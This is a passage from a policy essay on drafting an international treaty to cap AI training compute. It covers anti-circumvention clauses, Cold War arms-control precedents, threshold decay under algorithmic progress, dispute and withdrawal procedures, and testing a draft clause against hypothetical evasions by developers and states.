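compared with −3.6 under clear text alone. A state that does disclose has to defend the arrangement before it begins, when the other parties can still stop it.

### Accusations without a court

A judge eventually decides whether a tax scheme was abusive, but under a training treaty each government would interpret the general clause for itself, probably more strictly for its rival than for its own developers. It could then use the clause to justify sanctions or its own withdrawal. The burden would also be uneven, because an American company's lawyers would tell it to avoid anything that might count as circumvention, while a government that directs its own laboratories would not have to follow such advice.

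The history of missile defence lends this objection some support. The 1972 treaty limiting such defences came with an agreed statement about systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. It said that the two sides would discuss specific limits if such systems were created. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the statement allowed it to develop and test them, even in space. The Soviet defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, replied in Pravda that the statement covered only fixed, ground-based systems in the one area each side was allowed to defend. A translation appears in the CIA's *OSOLAPOV REJECTS REAGAN OFFER TO SHARE SDI* (1985). The parties had written the statement to control future technology, but it became the main argument for developing and testing that technology. The United States returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

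One reply is to provide safe harbours, which describe conduct that is certainly lawful. Annex A might permit anyone to combine models that have each been on sale separately for six months, as long as their total training compute is below a stated figure. This would spare most companies from worrying about the clause. But a safe harbour is itself a rule, and people can design their conduct to fall just within its limits. Article IV(3) of the MIRI draft lets parties conduct runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval, and a developer making fifty such runs on one model would claim express permission for each. A safe harbour should therefore depend on total compute, never on the compute of each part. It must also override the general ban, or nobody could rely on it. Because paragraph 2 could not then correct a mistake in Annex A, the list of safe harbours should be short.

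Advance rulings go further by letting a developer find out from the technical body whether its plan is lawful before anybody spends money on it. Article VIII(5) of the MIRI draft already provides something similar for research, with one division of the technical body answering questions from researchers, organisations and parties about where the restrictions begin. Extending this to training arrangements would be a small change. Published rulings would also gradually turn the standard into a set of rules, making it easier to apply.

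One difficulty is that the developer has to reveal its plans, which under the MIRI draft would go to both the US and Chinese governments. Another is that the technical body may fail to answer, because either government can veto its decisions. The treaty needs a default for such cases, and for large training arrangements the safer one is that the developer must wait, since a delay lasts some weeks but nobody can reliably recall a model once copies exist. That default would let one government stall the other's projects. Confining it to arrangements with a feature listed in Annex B would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

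The third reply is to tie the clause to objective indicators. In the same Pravda article, Sokolov insisted that a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk would only track objects in space. The 1972 treaty permitted space-tracking radars anywhere, but it allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood deep inside the Soviet Union and pointed across Siberia. Other countries could not verify its purpose, but anyone with a satellite could see its position and direction. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

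The chemical convention uses quantity in a similar way. A plant can count as a weapons production facility if it makes a dangerous chemical whose permitted uses need no more than one tonne a year. Inspectors of training arrangements could check whether each model does useful work by itself, whether anyone uses it separately, and whether the developer used more chip-hours than the direct route would have needed. Being close to the limit would be a poor indicator of circumvention, because a developer that uses 95% of what the treaty allows is complying.

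Indicators cannot stop a determined government from making a false accusation, but they make it harder to persuade allies to join in, which is when such an accusation does most of its damage. Of the three replies, combining indicators with disclosure seems the most dependable, because it does not require a body that both rivals will obey. If such a body existed, its rulings would add a good deal.

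### When a narrow rule is better

A general clause is a poor substitute for a specific rule that the drafters could have written. Drafters can foresee that developers will split training runs, and a cumulative count deals with this by adding the segments together. If the parties relied on paragraph 2 instead, they would have to argue about the main effect of every restart.

The same goes for disagreements that emerge during negotiations. The Americans and the Soviets knew before they signed SALT II that they disagreed about cruise missile technology, and they chose wording that each side could interpret differently. They may not have been able to agree on a treaty otherwise. But when negotiators find that they disagree about whether, say, the three specialist models are lawful, they should settle the point in the text or record that they could not.

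Severe penalties also call for narrow rules. It would be reckless to let a party bomb a data centre because it has concluded that the main effect of an arrangement was to avoid a threshold. The general clause should lead to something milder:

> If a Party has reason to suspect a breach of paragraph 2, it may require the records of the arrangement, an inspection, and a pause of up to 60 days. A suspected breach of paragraph 2 does not by itself justify sanctions or Protective Actions.

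A government that refuses the pause has then broken a rule with a specific date, so the other parties can respond without first agreeing on what circumvention means. They can use the 60 days to write a specific rule for the new arrangement. Under the invented figures above, the next case of the same kind would take them one day instead of ten.

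## Changing thresholds and settling disputes over meaning

The parties can write a new rule in sixty days only if the treaty gives them a quick procedure for adopting it. They would need such a procedure even if nobody looked for loopholes, because a fixed cap on compute permits more capable models every year as algorithms and training data improve.

### How fast a fixed cap loses force

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every h months. After t months, a cap of T permits a model that would originally have taken

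T × 2^(t/h)

If h is 8, the factor after 24 months is 2^3, or 8. A cap of 10^24 FLOP then permits models as capable as those that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train when the parties signed, about twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimated halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even this one estimate therefore allows a factor of 3 to 40 after two years.

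Most later estimates are faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year. Their results ranged from no fall to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the literature, accounts for reinforcement learning and other post-training, and estimates a tenfold fall a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60 was too high but the older figure of 3 was too low.

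| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Original compute of the models that a 10^24 cap permits after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, rounded | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10^26 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Tenfold a year is probably the best figure to plan with, but its 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which compounds to between 4-fold and 2,500-fold over two years. Its author admits that the guess might change from day to day.

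All these rates come from years when nobody capped training, and a cap could change them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. If that is right, a cap on the size of runs would also slow how fast algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability stagnates once compute stops growing, but adds that a lasting constraint might lead researchers to make better use of small runs. Small runs may still have much room to improve, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier.

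AI systems may also be speeding up the research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own research probably explains most of the acceleration.

The counting rules proposed earlier would remove the part of the problem that comes from distillation. Epoch AI's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the training compute. Under those rules, DistilBERT's total would include the compute used to train its teacher. Better data and better algorithms would still let developers train more capable models under the same cap.

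### Ways to change the number

If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the parties would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within two years to hold capability steady. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^22 FLOP is the level at which monitoring begins, not prohibition. Lowering the cap would therefore only delay capability gains. Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research too.

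A slow procedure wastes some of that time. The last column of the table shows how much the old cap loosens before a new one takes effect, assuming it loosens tenfold a year.

| Method | Shortest time to take effect | Who has to agree | Loosening meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | Often several years | Each government, usually with its legislature | 1,000-fold in three years |
| Tacit acceptance (shipping safety) | 18 months after adoption | Two-thirds of those voting, but objectors can stay out | 32-fold |
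| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | About a year after the proposal | All parties, or failing that two-thirds, with majorities of both rich and developing countries | 10-fold |
| Technical annex (Chemical Weapons Convention) | About nine months after the council recommends it | Everyone, by not objecting, or else the parties' conference | 6-fold |
| Emergency change (MIRI draft) | Immediately, for 30 days | The technical body's head, then the United States and China | None at first |
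| Automatic schedule | On a date in the treaty | Everyone, at signature | None, if the schedule is right |

Governments adopted tacit acceptance for shipping rules because the older method had failed. Under their 1960 safety convention, an amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and no amendment from 1966 to 1973 got it. The 1974 convention treats silence as consent. An amendment takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. However, a government that objects can keep following the old rule. That is tolerable for lifeboat rules, but the United States would be unlikely to accept a lower training cap if China kept the old one.

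The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits through adjustments, which bind every party, including those that vote against them. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 turned the cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date for developed countries to 1996. The procedure covers only chemicals already on the list, so a similar one for AI could lower a compute cap but not add a capability test. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on a matter of security.

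Changing the cap through an annex is quicker than formally amending the treaty, but the treaty has to state that this is allowed. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, let a joint commission revise the technical protocol without a formal amendment only if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. A similar clause would not allow a training cap to be lowered, because that would plainly affect substantive obligations.

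Under the draft treaty, the two members of the Executive Council can amend anything if they agree, while other parties can only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. Consensus does make the number harder to raise, but a fixed limit becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to veto every cut. The review conferences, scheduled every three years, would come too late to help, because if algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the cap would have loosened a thousandfold before the first conference met.

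The emergency power has the same weakness. The technical body's head, the Director-General, can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it, so a developer could wait a month. The text is also unclear on whether the Director-General may renew the change, and whether a government may use its general veto over the technical body on the first day.

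An automatic schedule reverses the default, because the cap falls unless both governments agree to hold it. The difficulty is choosing the rate. If the parties assume a halving time of eight months and the truth is tenfold a year, the cap after two years permits models 12.5 times too large. If they make the opposite mistake, the cap is 12.5 times too strict. A rate in between limits the damage:

> The limit falls by half every six months, but not below 10^22 FLOP. The Executive Council may, by consensus, reduce or cancel a cut if it publishes test results that justify doing so. An emergency cut by the Director-General stays in force until the Council lifts it by consensus.

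After two years this cap would be a sixteenth of the original. What it permits would have grown about sixfold at Epoch AI's rate, or halved at the 2024 rate. The technical body could supply the test results, since article XIII of the draft lets it evaluate models trained within the limits. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. The evidence for cancelling a cut should meet the same standard, or the two governments could secretly trade favours.

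### Carve-outs

Governments could also trade favours under article IV(4), which allows exemptions for medical technology, safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and anything else the Director-General deems safe, with no maximum size or end date. A general-purpose model trained on every medical journal could qualify as medical technology at 10^25 FLOP, although it could also write software. Each government could veto the other's exemptions, but might let them pass if the other does the same.

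The Montreal Protocol faced something similar with methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Developed countries were to stop using it in 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. That year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Because each exemption had to be renewed, and growers were finding substitutes, the American total fell almost to nothing by 2016. A carve-out for training needs the same limits:

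> An authorisation shall name one model, its purpose and a maximum cumulative compute, which may not exceed three times the limit. The authorisation lasts 12 months. The developer shall not use the model, or anything descended from it, for another purpose.

The restriction on use is hard to check once copies leave a monitored site, so the maximum size is the more dependable safeguard.

### "Other physical principles"

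Changing a threshold does not help when the parties disagree about what it applies to. The longest argument of this kind in arms control concerned three provisions of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Under Agreed Statement D, if systems based on "other physical principles" were created in the future, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion".

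In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence that came to include lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. Eight days later the Secretary of State, George Shultz, called this broad interpretation fully justified but promised that the programme would stay within the narrow interpretation.

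The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued for the broad reading. He said the words "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the technology of 1972, so article V did not cover lasers. If it had, he argued, the parties would not have needed Statement D. Sofaer also found evidence in the classified negotiating record that the Soviet side had resisted American attempts to ban future technology. He reasoned that if the Soviet Union had never accepted such a ban, the United States was not bound by one either.

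Defenders of the narrow reading replied that article II defines a system by its function, and that "currently" shows the list describes only what existed at the time. On their reading, Statement D still had a purpose. Article III let each side keep fixed, land-based defences at specified sites, and the statement stopped either side from deploying lasers there without a further agreement. The statement opens by referring to "the obligation not to deploy", so it would be odd if it loosened the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and its legal adviser, John Rhinelander, supported the narrow reading. Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, came to support the broad one.

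In 1972 officials told senators that the ban covered future systems, and Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty partly because it would prohibit testing a laser in space. In March 1987 Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reported on the Senate's debates, later practice and the negotiating record. He found some ambiguity in the negotiating record, but not enough to show that the Nixon administration had made one agreement with Moscow and presented a different one to the Senate.

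Congress then restricted funding for tests that the narrow reading did not allow. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that no president could depart from the shared understanding on which it had consented.

The narrow reading seems clearly better, since the broad one turns a safeguard into a permission. But until the official return to it in 1993, what kept the United States within it was the Senate's power over money, and a government without an independent legislature would not have faced that obstacle. Statement D also left an opening by promising a discussion without stating what applied until the discussion ended. A training treaty should fill that gap:

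> The limit applies to any new method of producing models until the Parties agree on a specific rule for it. The items in a list are examples unless this Agreement states otherwise. The signed record of what the Parties understood each defined term to mean is part of this Agreement.

The last sentence deals with the negotiating record. In the 1980s the Americans argued over their own side's memoranda and cables, which the Soviet Union had never approved and senators had not seen before they voted. A joint record, published before ratification, would give both countries' officials and legislatures the same evidence. Preparing it would take time and would expose some disagreements that negotiators might have preferred to ignore.

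### A procedure for disputes

The ABM Treaty assigned compliance questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in private at least twice a year. The commission worked out detailed procedures for dismantling weapons and cleared up some misunderstandings. But it could not rule on anything, and neither side had to answer by a fixed date. American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union took six years to admit that it violated the treaty.

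Article XI of the draft is much faster. A party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Even so, 10,000 H100s could reach the cap before the acknowledgement was due. The draft sets no deadline for the Executive Council. The Council can find a violation only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. Article XI also doesn't require anyone to stop the disputed activity in the meantime.

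A standing commission should therefore come with a duty to suspend, extending the 60-day pause proposed for suspected circumvention to disputes about any other article:

> (1) If a Party questions in writing whether an identified activity is lawful, the other Party shall suspend it within 12 hours and explain it within five days. (2) Three experts, one from each side and one chosen by lot from a list both have approved, shall decide by majority within 60 days whether the suspension continues until the Parties settle the question. If the experts do not decide in that time, the suspension ends. (3) Each Party may require up to four suspensions a year and loses one from the next year's allowance each time the experts find its question unfounded.

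During a suspension, the developer can save the model and use the chips for other work, which limits the disruption. The experts would decide only whether the activity could resume, not whether anyone had broken the treaty, because great powers seldom accept binding rulings on security. A rival could still use its four suspensions to delay the other side's most important projects by up to 60 days each. The commission should publish every settled question as an agreed statement, so that the next dispute starts from it.

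### Responses that remove the gain

If the Executive Council does find a violation, article XI lets it require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. It does not match these responses to particular kinds of breach. A ladder agreed in advance would leave less to argue about:

| Conduct | Response | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Late report or honest counting error | Corrected records and extra inspections | A request from the technical body |
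| Refusal to suspend a disputed activity | No new chips, and the site's chips switched off | The missed deadline |
| Training above the limit | The model sealed, and the chips that trained it switched off for two years | Inspectors' count of the compute |
| Large secret training that continues after a warning | Sanctions, then force as a last resort | A decision by each government |

The third response targets chips because, as Barnett notes, a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model. Even the strongest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Switching off the chips at least makes the model harder to use and build on.

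A veto could block any of these steps unless the treaty makes them automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if one of the other participants reported serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but it could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China could not veto the move, but they rejected it as legally invalid, so the mechanism did not secure their compliance.

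The equivalent for chips would be hardware that stops working without regular approval. Scher and colleagues mention locks that need approval from several parties, but only as a possible way to deter withdrawal. With such locks, a party that missed a deadline would lose computing power even if its allies disputed the reasons.

Article XII needs tighter limits than the rest of the ladder. It lets a party sabotage or bomb AI hardware on its own assessment of the evidence, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action meets the article's conditions. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards by consensus, so a council member that acted rashly could veto criticism of itself. The article also relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would doubt that training a model comes close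 to one. The Charter also prevails over conflicting treaties. A safer clause would confine force to cases the Security Council has authorised or the Charter otherwise permits, though it would deter less.

### Leaving the treaty

A state that has gained by evasion may try to keep the gain by withdrawing. In March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the period ended. In January 2003, it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve.

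Requiring notice before withdrawal may achieve little, even when a government complies. The United States gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required and left in June 2002. Two days later it broke ground in Alaska for missile interceptors. Article XV of the draft requires 12 months' notice, but a government that left with 100,000 H100s could still exceed the cap a hundredfold within a month of leaving.

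Scher and colleagues therefore require the departing state to disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad, under supervision, before the notice expires. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. The Executive Council has to approve the arrangements, so if China or the United States were leaving, it could veto its own disarmament. The clause also needs to deal with cancelled notices and unfinished disputes:

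> Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after notice. If a Party cancels or suspends its notice, the full period starts again. Notice does not end a suspension, a dispute or liability for an earlier breach. The withdrawing Party shall disable its covered chips within six months of giving notice and shall not vote on the arrangements.

In the illustrative model, a state that could no longer benefit from evasion gained 1 by leaving, so exit terms that made it lose more than 1 would keep it in. Those terms might also keep it from joining, because few governments would agree to give up their computing industry if they later left. A major power could also refuse to disable its chips by the deadline. It would then be breaking an obligation while still a party, and the others would have six months to respond before it left.

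## Testing a draft clause against hypothetical cases

It took eight years and a second conference to close the carrier exemption of 1922. If a delegate at the first conference had asked how the treaty would count a 9,000-ton carrier, the exemption might have been closed in an afternoon. Negotiators of a training treaty can ask such questions systematically before they sign.

### A review before signature

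Three teams read the draft. The counsel team acts for a party that wants to train more than the drafters intended, and writes the strongest argument that its client has complied. The inspection team has to work out what happened from only the evidence inspectors would have, such as chip registers, power readings and hashes. The overreach team looks for ordinary conduct that the draft would catch by mistake.

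The inspection team's work is most useful as a blind test, in which the organisers mix files from runs that break the rule with files from compliant sites, without telling the team which are which. If the team identifies 18 of the 20 files from violating runs, its detection rate is 90%, but with so few files the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%. The share of compliant files that the team wrongly flags is an estimate of its false-alarm rate.

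For each case, the teams record whether the conduct violates the clause, whether it defeats the clause's purpose, what would reveal it and which change would fix the draft. If the conduct defeats the purpose without violating the clause, the clause needs new wording. If the clause prohibits harmless conduct, it needs an exemption. If the clause already prohibits the conduct but inspectors cannot detect it, the negotiators should work on sensors and access rather than wording. The teams retest every case after each redraft, since fixing one can create a problem in another.

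Opponents of a treaty can also use such tests to defeat it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that the political advantage lies with whoever can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. He recommends agreeing on the threats in advance, disclosing who pays for the tests, having others replicate them, and reporting confidence intervals. For sensitive cases, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods secret and publish only the conclusions and their uncertainty. The parties should therefore fix the list of cases, including the numbers in each case, before anyone knows the results.

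### The obligation under test

Daley's article also contains a suitable obligation to test. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. In one sentence, with an illustrative threshold, it might read:

> A Party shall declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than 10^25 FLOP on covered chips, and shall not conduct or permit such a run unless it has declared the run and inspectors are monitoring it.

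This sentence lets both countries keep developing AI, with no model banned, and gives each warning of what the other is about to train. A party therefore defeats the purpose if it obtains a model on the scale of a 10^25 run without the other party having had notice of it. In the hypothetical cases, an annex defines covered chips as those scoring at least 4,800 on total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules.

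| Case | Is the text broken? | Is the purpose defeated? | What would reveal it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive runs: 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then 6 × 10^24 on the saved model | Arguably not | Yes | Hashes showing that the later run began with the earlier run's parameters | Count all training of a model together |
| Shared run: firms in two states supply 9 × 10^24 each | Disputed | Yes | Traffic between the sites that no declared work explains | Make each state responsible for the whole total |
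| Training labelled as evaluation: a 1.2 × 10^25 "test campaign" that updates the model | Yes, on the better reading | Yes | The rhythm of the site's power use, and changed parameters | Define training by what the computation does |
| Large teacher, small student: a declared teacher of 8 × 10^25 and an undeclared student of 5 × 10^24 | No | Largely | The teacher's outputs in the student's training data | Include the teacher's compute in the student's total |
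| Chips just outside the definition: 20,000 chips scoring 4,700 perform 1.2 × 10^25 in two months | No | Yes | The site's power use and purchase records | Count computation on any chip |
| Hosting in a non-party: a company from a member state rents 20,000 H100s abroad for 30 days and uses 2 × 10^25 | Disputed | Yes | Payments, contracts and satellite images | Extend the duty to a party's nationals and companies |
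| Better algorithm: a run of 8 × 10^24 matches an older model that took 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes, though nobody has evaded anything | Capability tests | Lower the threshold over time and add a capability trigger |

### Computation that the sentence fails to add up

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, discuss successive runs in domestic law. They would count the later training once it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law. Because a model's test loss varies by about 1% by chance, they look for an improvement of 2%, which takes

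0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They round this up to 15%.

The later run in the table uses 75% as much compute as the earlier one, so it would count under their rule. But like the European one-third rule, theirs gives the largest models the largest allowance. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 15% is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the whole threshold. Counting everything and exempting a small fixed amount is safer. The European Commission already treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as work on the same model.

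In the shared run, the counsel team can argue that each state permitted only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The other parties will answer that the two firms trained one model in one run, which used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second reading seems better, but the clause does not settle which state must declare the run, and each might wait for the other. Inspectors would have some evidence of a joint run if they had installed the gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, because weeks of exchanged model updates would appear in both sites' traffic. The gateway cannot help with undeclared sites.

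Counsel for the company with the "test campaign" could cite the Commission's guidelines, which leave model evaluations out of the compute count. But that exclusion covers only purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model, and this campaign updates the model's parameters. Detecting the campaign is harder than classifying it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which gives the site's power use a rhythm that serving users does not produce. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

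The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so testing 100 honest sites every day would produce about 37 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate. These figures come from simulated power data, and the method detects any load with a similar cycle, not only training. It may also work less well on reinforcement learning that spends most of its time generating attempts. Inspectors should therefore respond to an alarm by comparing saved copies of the model, which would show whether its parameters had changed.

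An evaluation run in good faith can also become part of training if the developer later trains on the model's best answers. The compute used to generate those answers should then count toward the training total, as with old chatbot conversations, so the developer would have to recalculate that total before training on them.

In the teacher and student case, the other party has had warning of the teacher but not of the student, which has many of the teacher's abilities but took little compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that learning from an existing model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, so the student could be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They recommend raising the student's compute count by up to that factor, so that inspectors do not have to trace the teacher. However, tenfold is near the top of the range, so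 the adjustment would overstate what a student gained from a weak teacher. If the records exist, adding the teacher's actual compute to the student's is more accurate, and here it gives 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's rule is weaker than it appeared earlier, because the annex to its guidelines says providers need not count the compute used to train parent models for distillation. The summary by Technology's Legal Edge contradicts the annex by reporting that the Commission does count this compute. A treaty that copied the European rule would leave the same gap.

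### Chips and places outside the text

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement has to specify which types of chip it tracks, and they leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research. The draft sentence uses one list to determine both which chips inspectors watch and which computation counts towards the threshold. The list has to be short enough for inspectors to manage, but the count need not be limited to the chips on it. If computation on any chip counts, the computation on the 20,000 chips scoring 4,700 breaks the rule even though their owner never had to register them.

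Inspectors still have to find clusters that fall below the MIRI draft's registration limit. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that many such clusters could together exceed 10^25 FLOP. Rahman considers chip registries, memory limits and whistleblower programmes among the most effective countermeasures.

In the case of the company that rents chips abroad, the word "permit" raises the same dispute as "jurisdiction" does in the MIRI draft. Even if the other parties win that dispute, the inspection team has no sensors or register to work with. Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would depend on cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services. Without that cooperation, a party can forbid its companies to train above the threshold abroad, but inspectors cannot enter the sites to check that they comply.

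The developer with a better algorithm has complied with the clause under any reading of "training run." Daley treats this as a different problem from a hidden cluster or a divided run, because the relationship between compute and capability has changed. The available repairs are a threshold that falls over time and a duty to declare smaller runs if the developer expects them to produce a dangerous ability.

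### Three harmless cases

| Case | Caught by the original sentence? | Caught if all earlier training counts? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather service trains a forecasting model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Declaration, with lighter monitoring |
| A hospital adds 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP to a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Exemption for small additions |
| An undeclared run exceeds the threshold by 2% | Yes | Yes | Stop and declare, with no finding of violation |

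The Commission gives a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model outside its rules for general-purpose AI. That is ten times the compute that normally indicates a general-purpose model, but the weather model can perform only a narrow set of tasks. A regulator can check the capabilities of a finished model, but a treaty that gives warning has to apply before training, when a government could describe almost anything as a weather model. Requiring a declaration puts little burden on a real weather service, which has no reason to hide its work and can still train its model. The technical body can then reduce the monitoring and restore it if tests show that the model can also write software.

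The hospital case shows why the overreach team has to go through its cases again after a redraft. The original sentence doesn't cover the hospital's fine-tuning, but the redraft counts earlier training, which puts the hospital over the threshold before it has started. Many others could be in the same position. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, although only those based on the largest versions would exceed 10^25.

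An exemption of 10^23 FLOP would be more than 400 times what the hospital needs. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $100 million. If cost rises in proportion to compute, 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000 and the hospital's work about $240. The European allowance for modifying a large model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as a third of 10^25 FLOP, would also exempt the hospital, but it would let a developer add 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without giving notice.

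In the accidental overrun case, a developer plans an undeclared run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP but misjudges its chips' efficiency and reaches 1.02 × 10^25. The excess takes about 14 hours on 10,000 H100s. The Commission accepts estimates that a provider believes are accurate to within 30%. That tolerance would excuse this developer, but it would also excuse one that reached 1.28 × 10^25.

The nuclear powers' understanding about tests slightly over 150 kilotons is a better model. In 1976 President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, set out the American position in a memorandum (Scowcroft, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*). The ambassador in Moscow was not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach, and the government would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. Because the position named no figure,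 weapons designers had no new number to aim for, but the meaning of "slight" remained open to argument. Under the memorandum, American designers could aim for yields of up to 150 kilotons. A designer who aims exactly at a limit will exceed it about half the time if the errors are symmetrical.

A training treaty can safely specify a numerical tolerance for overruns if it also requires the developer to stop. Scher and colleagues require a party that discovers an overrun to halt the run, report it, and resume only with approval. A developer that has to stop and declare the model anyway gains very little by aiming for the tolerance.

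### The revised article

A drafter making these repairs might borrow the wording proposed earlier for a cap and cover training that "raises" a model's cumulative compute above the threshold. In the next round, the counsel team would point out that a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is already above a threshold of 10^25, so its owner could declare one run and then train the model indefinitely without further notice. The illustrative version below, which no government has proposed, avoids that wording.

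> (1) The purpose of this Article is to warn every Party, before training begins, of any model that will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
>
> (2) No Party shall conduct, permit or assist training of a model whose cumulative compute exceeds, or will exceed, 10^25 FLOP unless it has declared the training 30 days in advance and the technical body is monitoring it.
>
> (3) Training is any computation, on any chips and under any name, that changes a model's parameters or generates material from which anyone chooses training data.
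>
> (4) Cumulative compute is all training, by anyone, of the model and its ancestors. An ancestor is a model whose parameters, or outputs obtained for training, went into the model or another ancestor.
>
> (5) Each Party that contributes computation is responsible for the whole total. A Party is also responsible for its nationals, and for companies that it or they control, in any State. It shall forbid them to exceed the threshold where the technical body has no access.
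>
> (6) Paragraph 2 does not apply to a developer whose own work on a model and its descendants totals less than 10^23 FLOP.
>
> (7) The technical body may reduce its monitoring of a model built for one narrow task, unless tests show wider abilities.
>
> (8) An excess of up to 5% is not a violation if the developer stops when its records show the excess and the Party declares it within 24 hours. Each Party may rely on this paragraph at most twice a year.
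>
> (9) The threshold decreases on the dates in Annex A. A Party shall also declare any training that it expects to produce an ability listed in Annex B.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "warn every Party, before training begins" | Interpreters can use this purpose to choose between readings, but it is too narrow to make every strong model a breach. |
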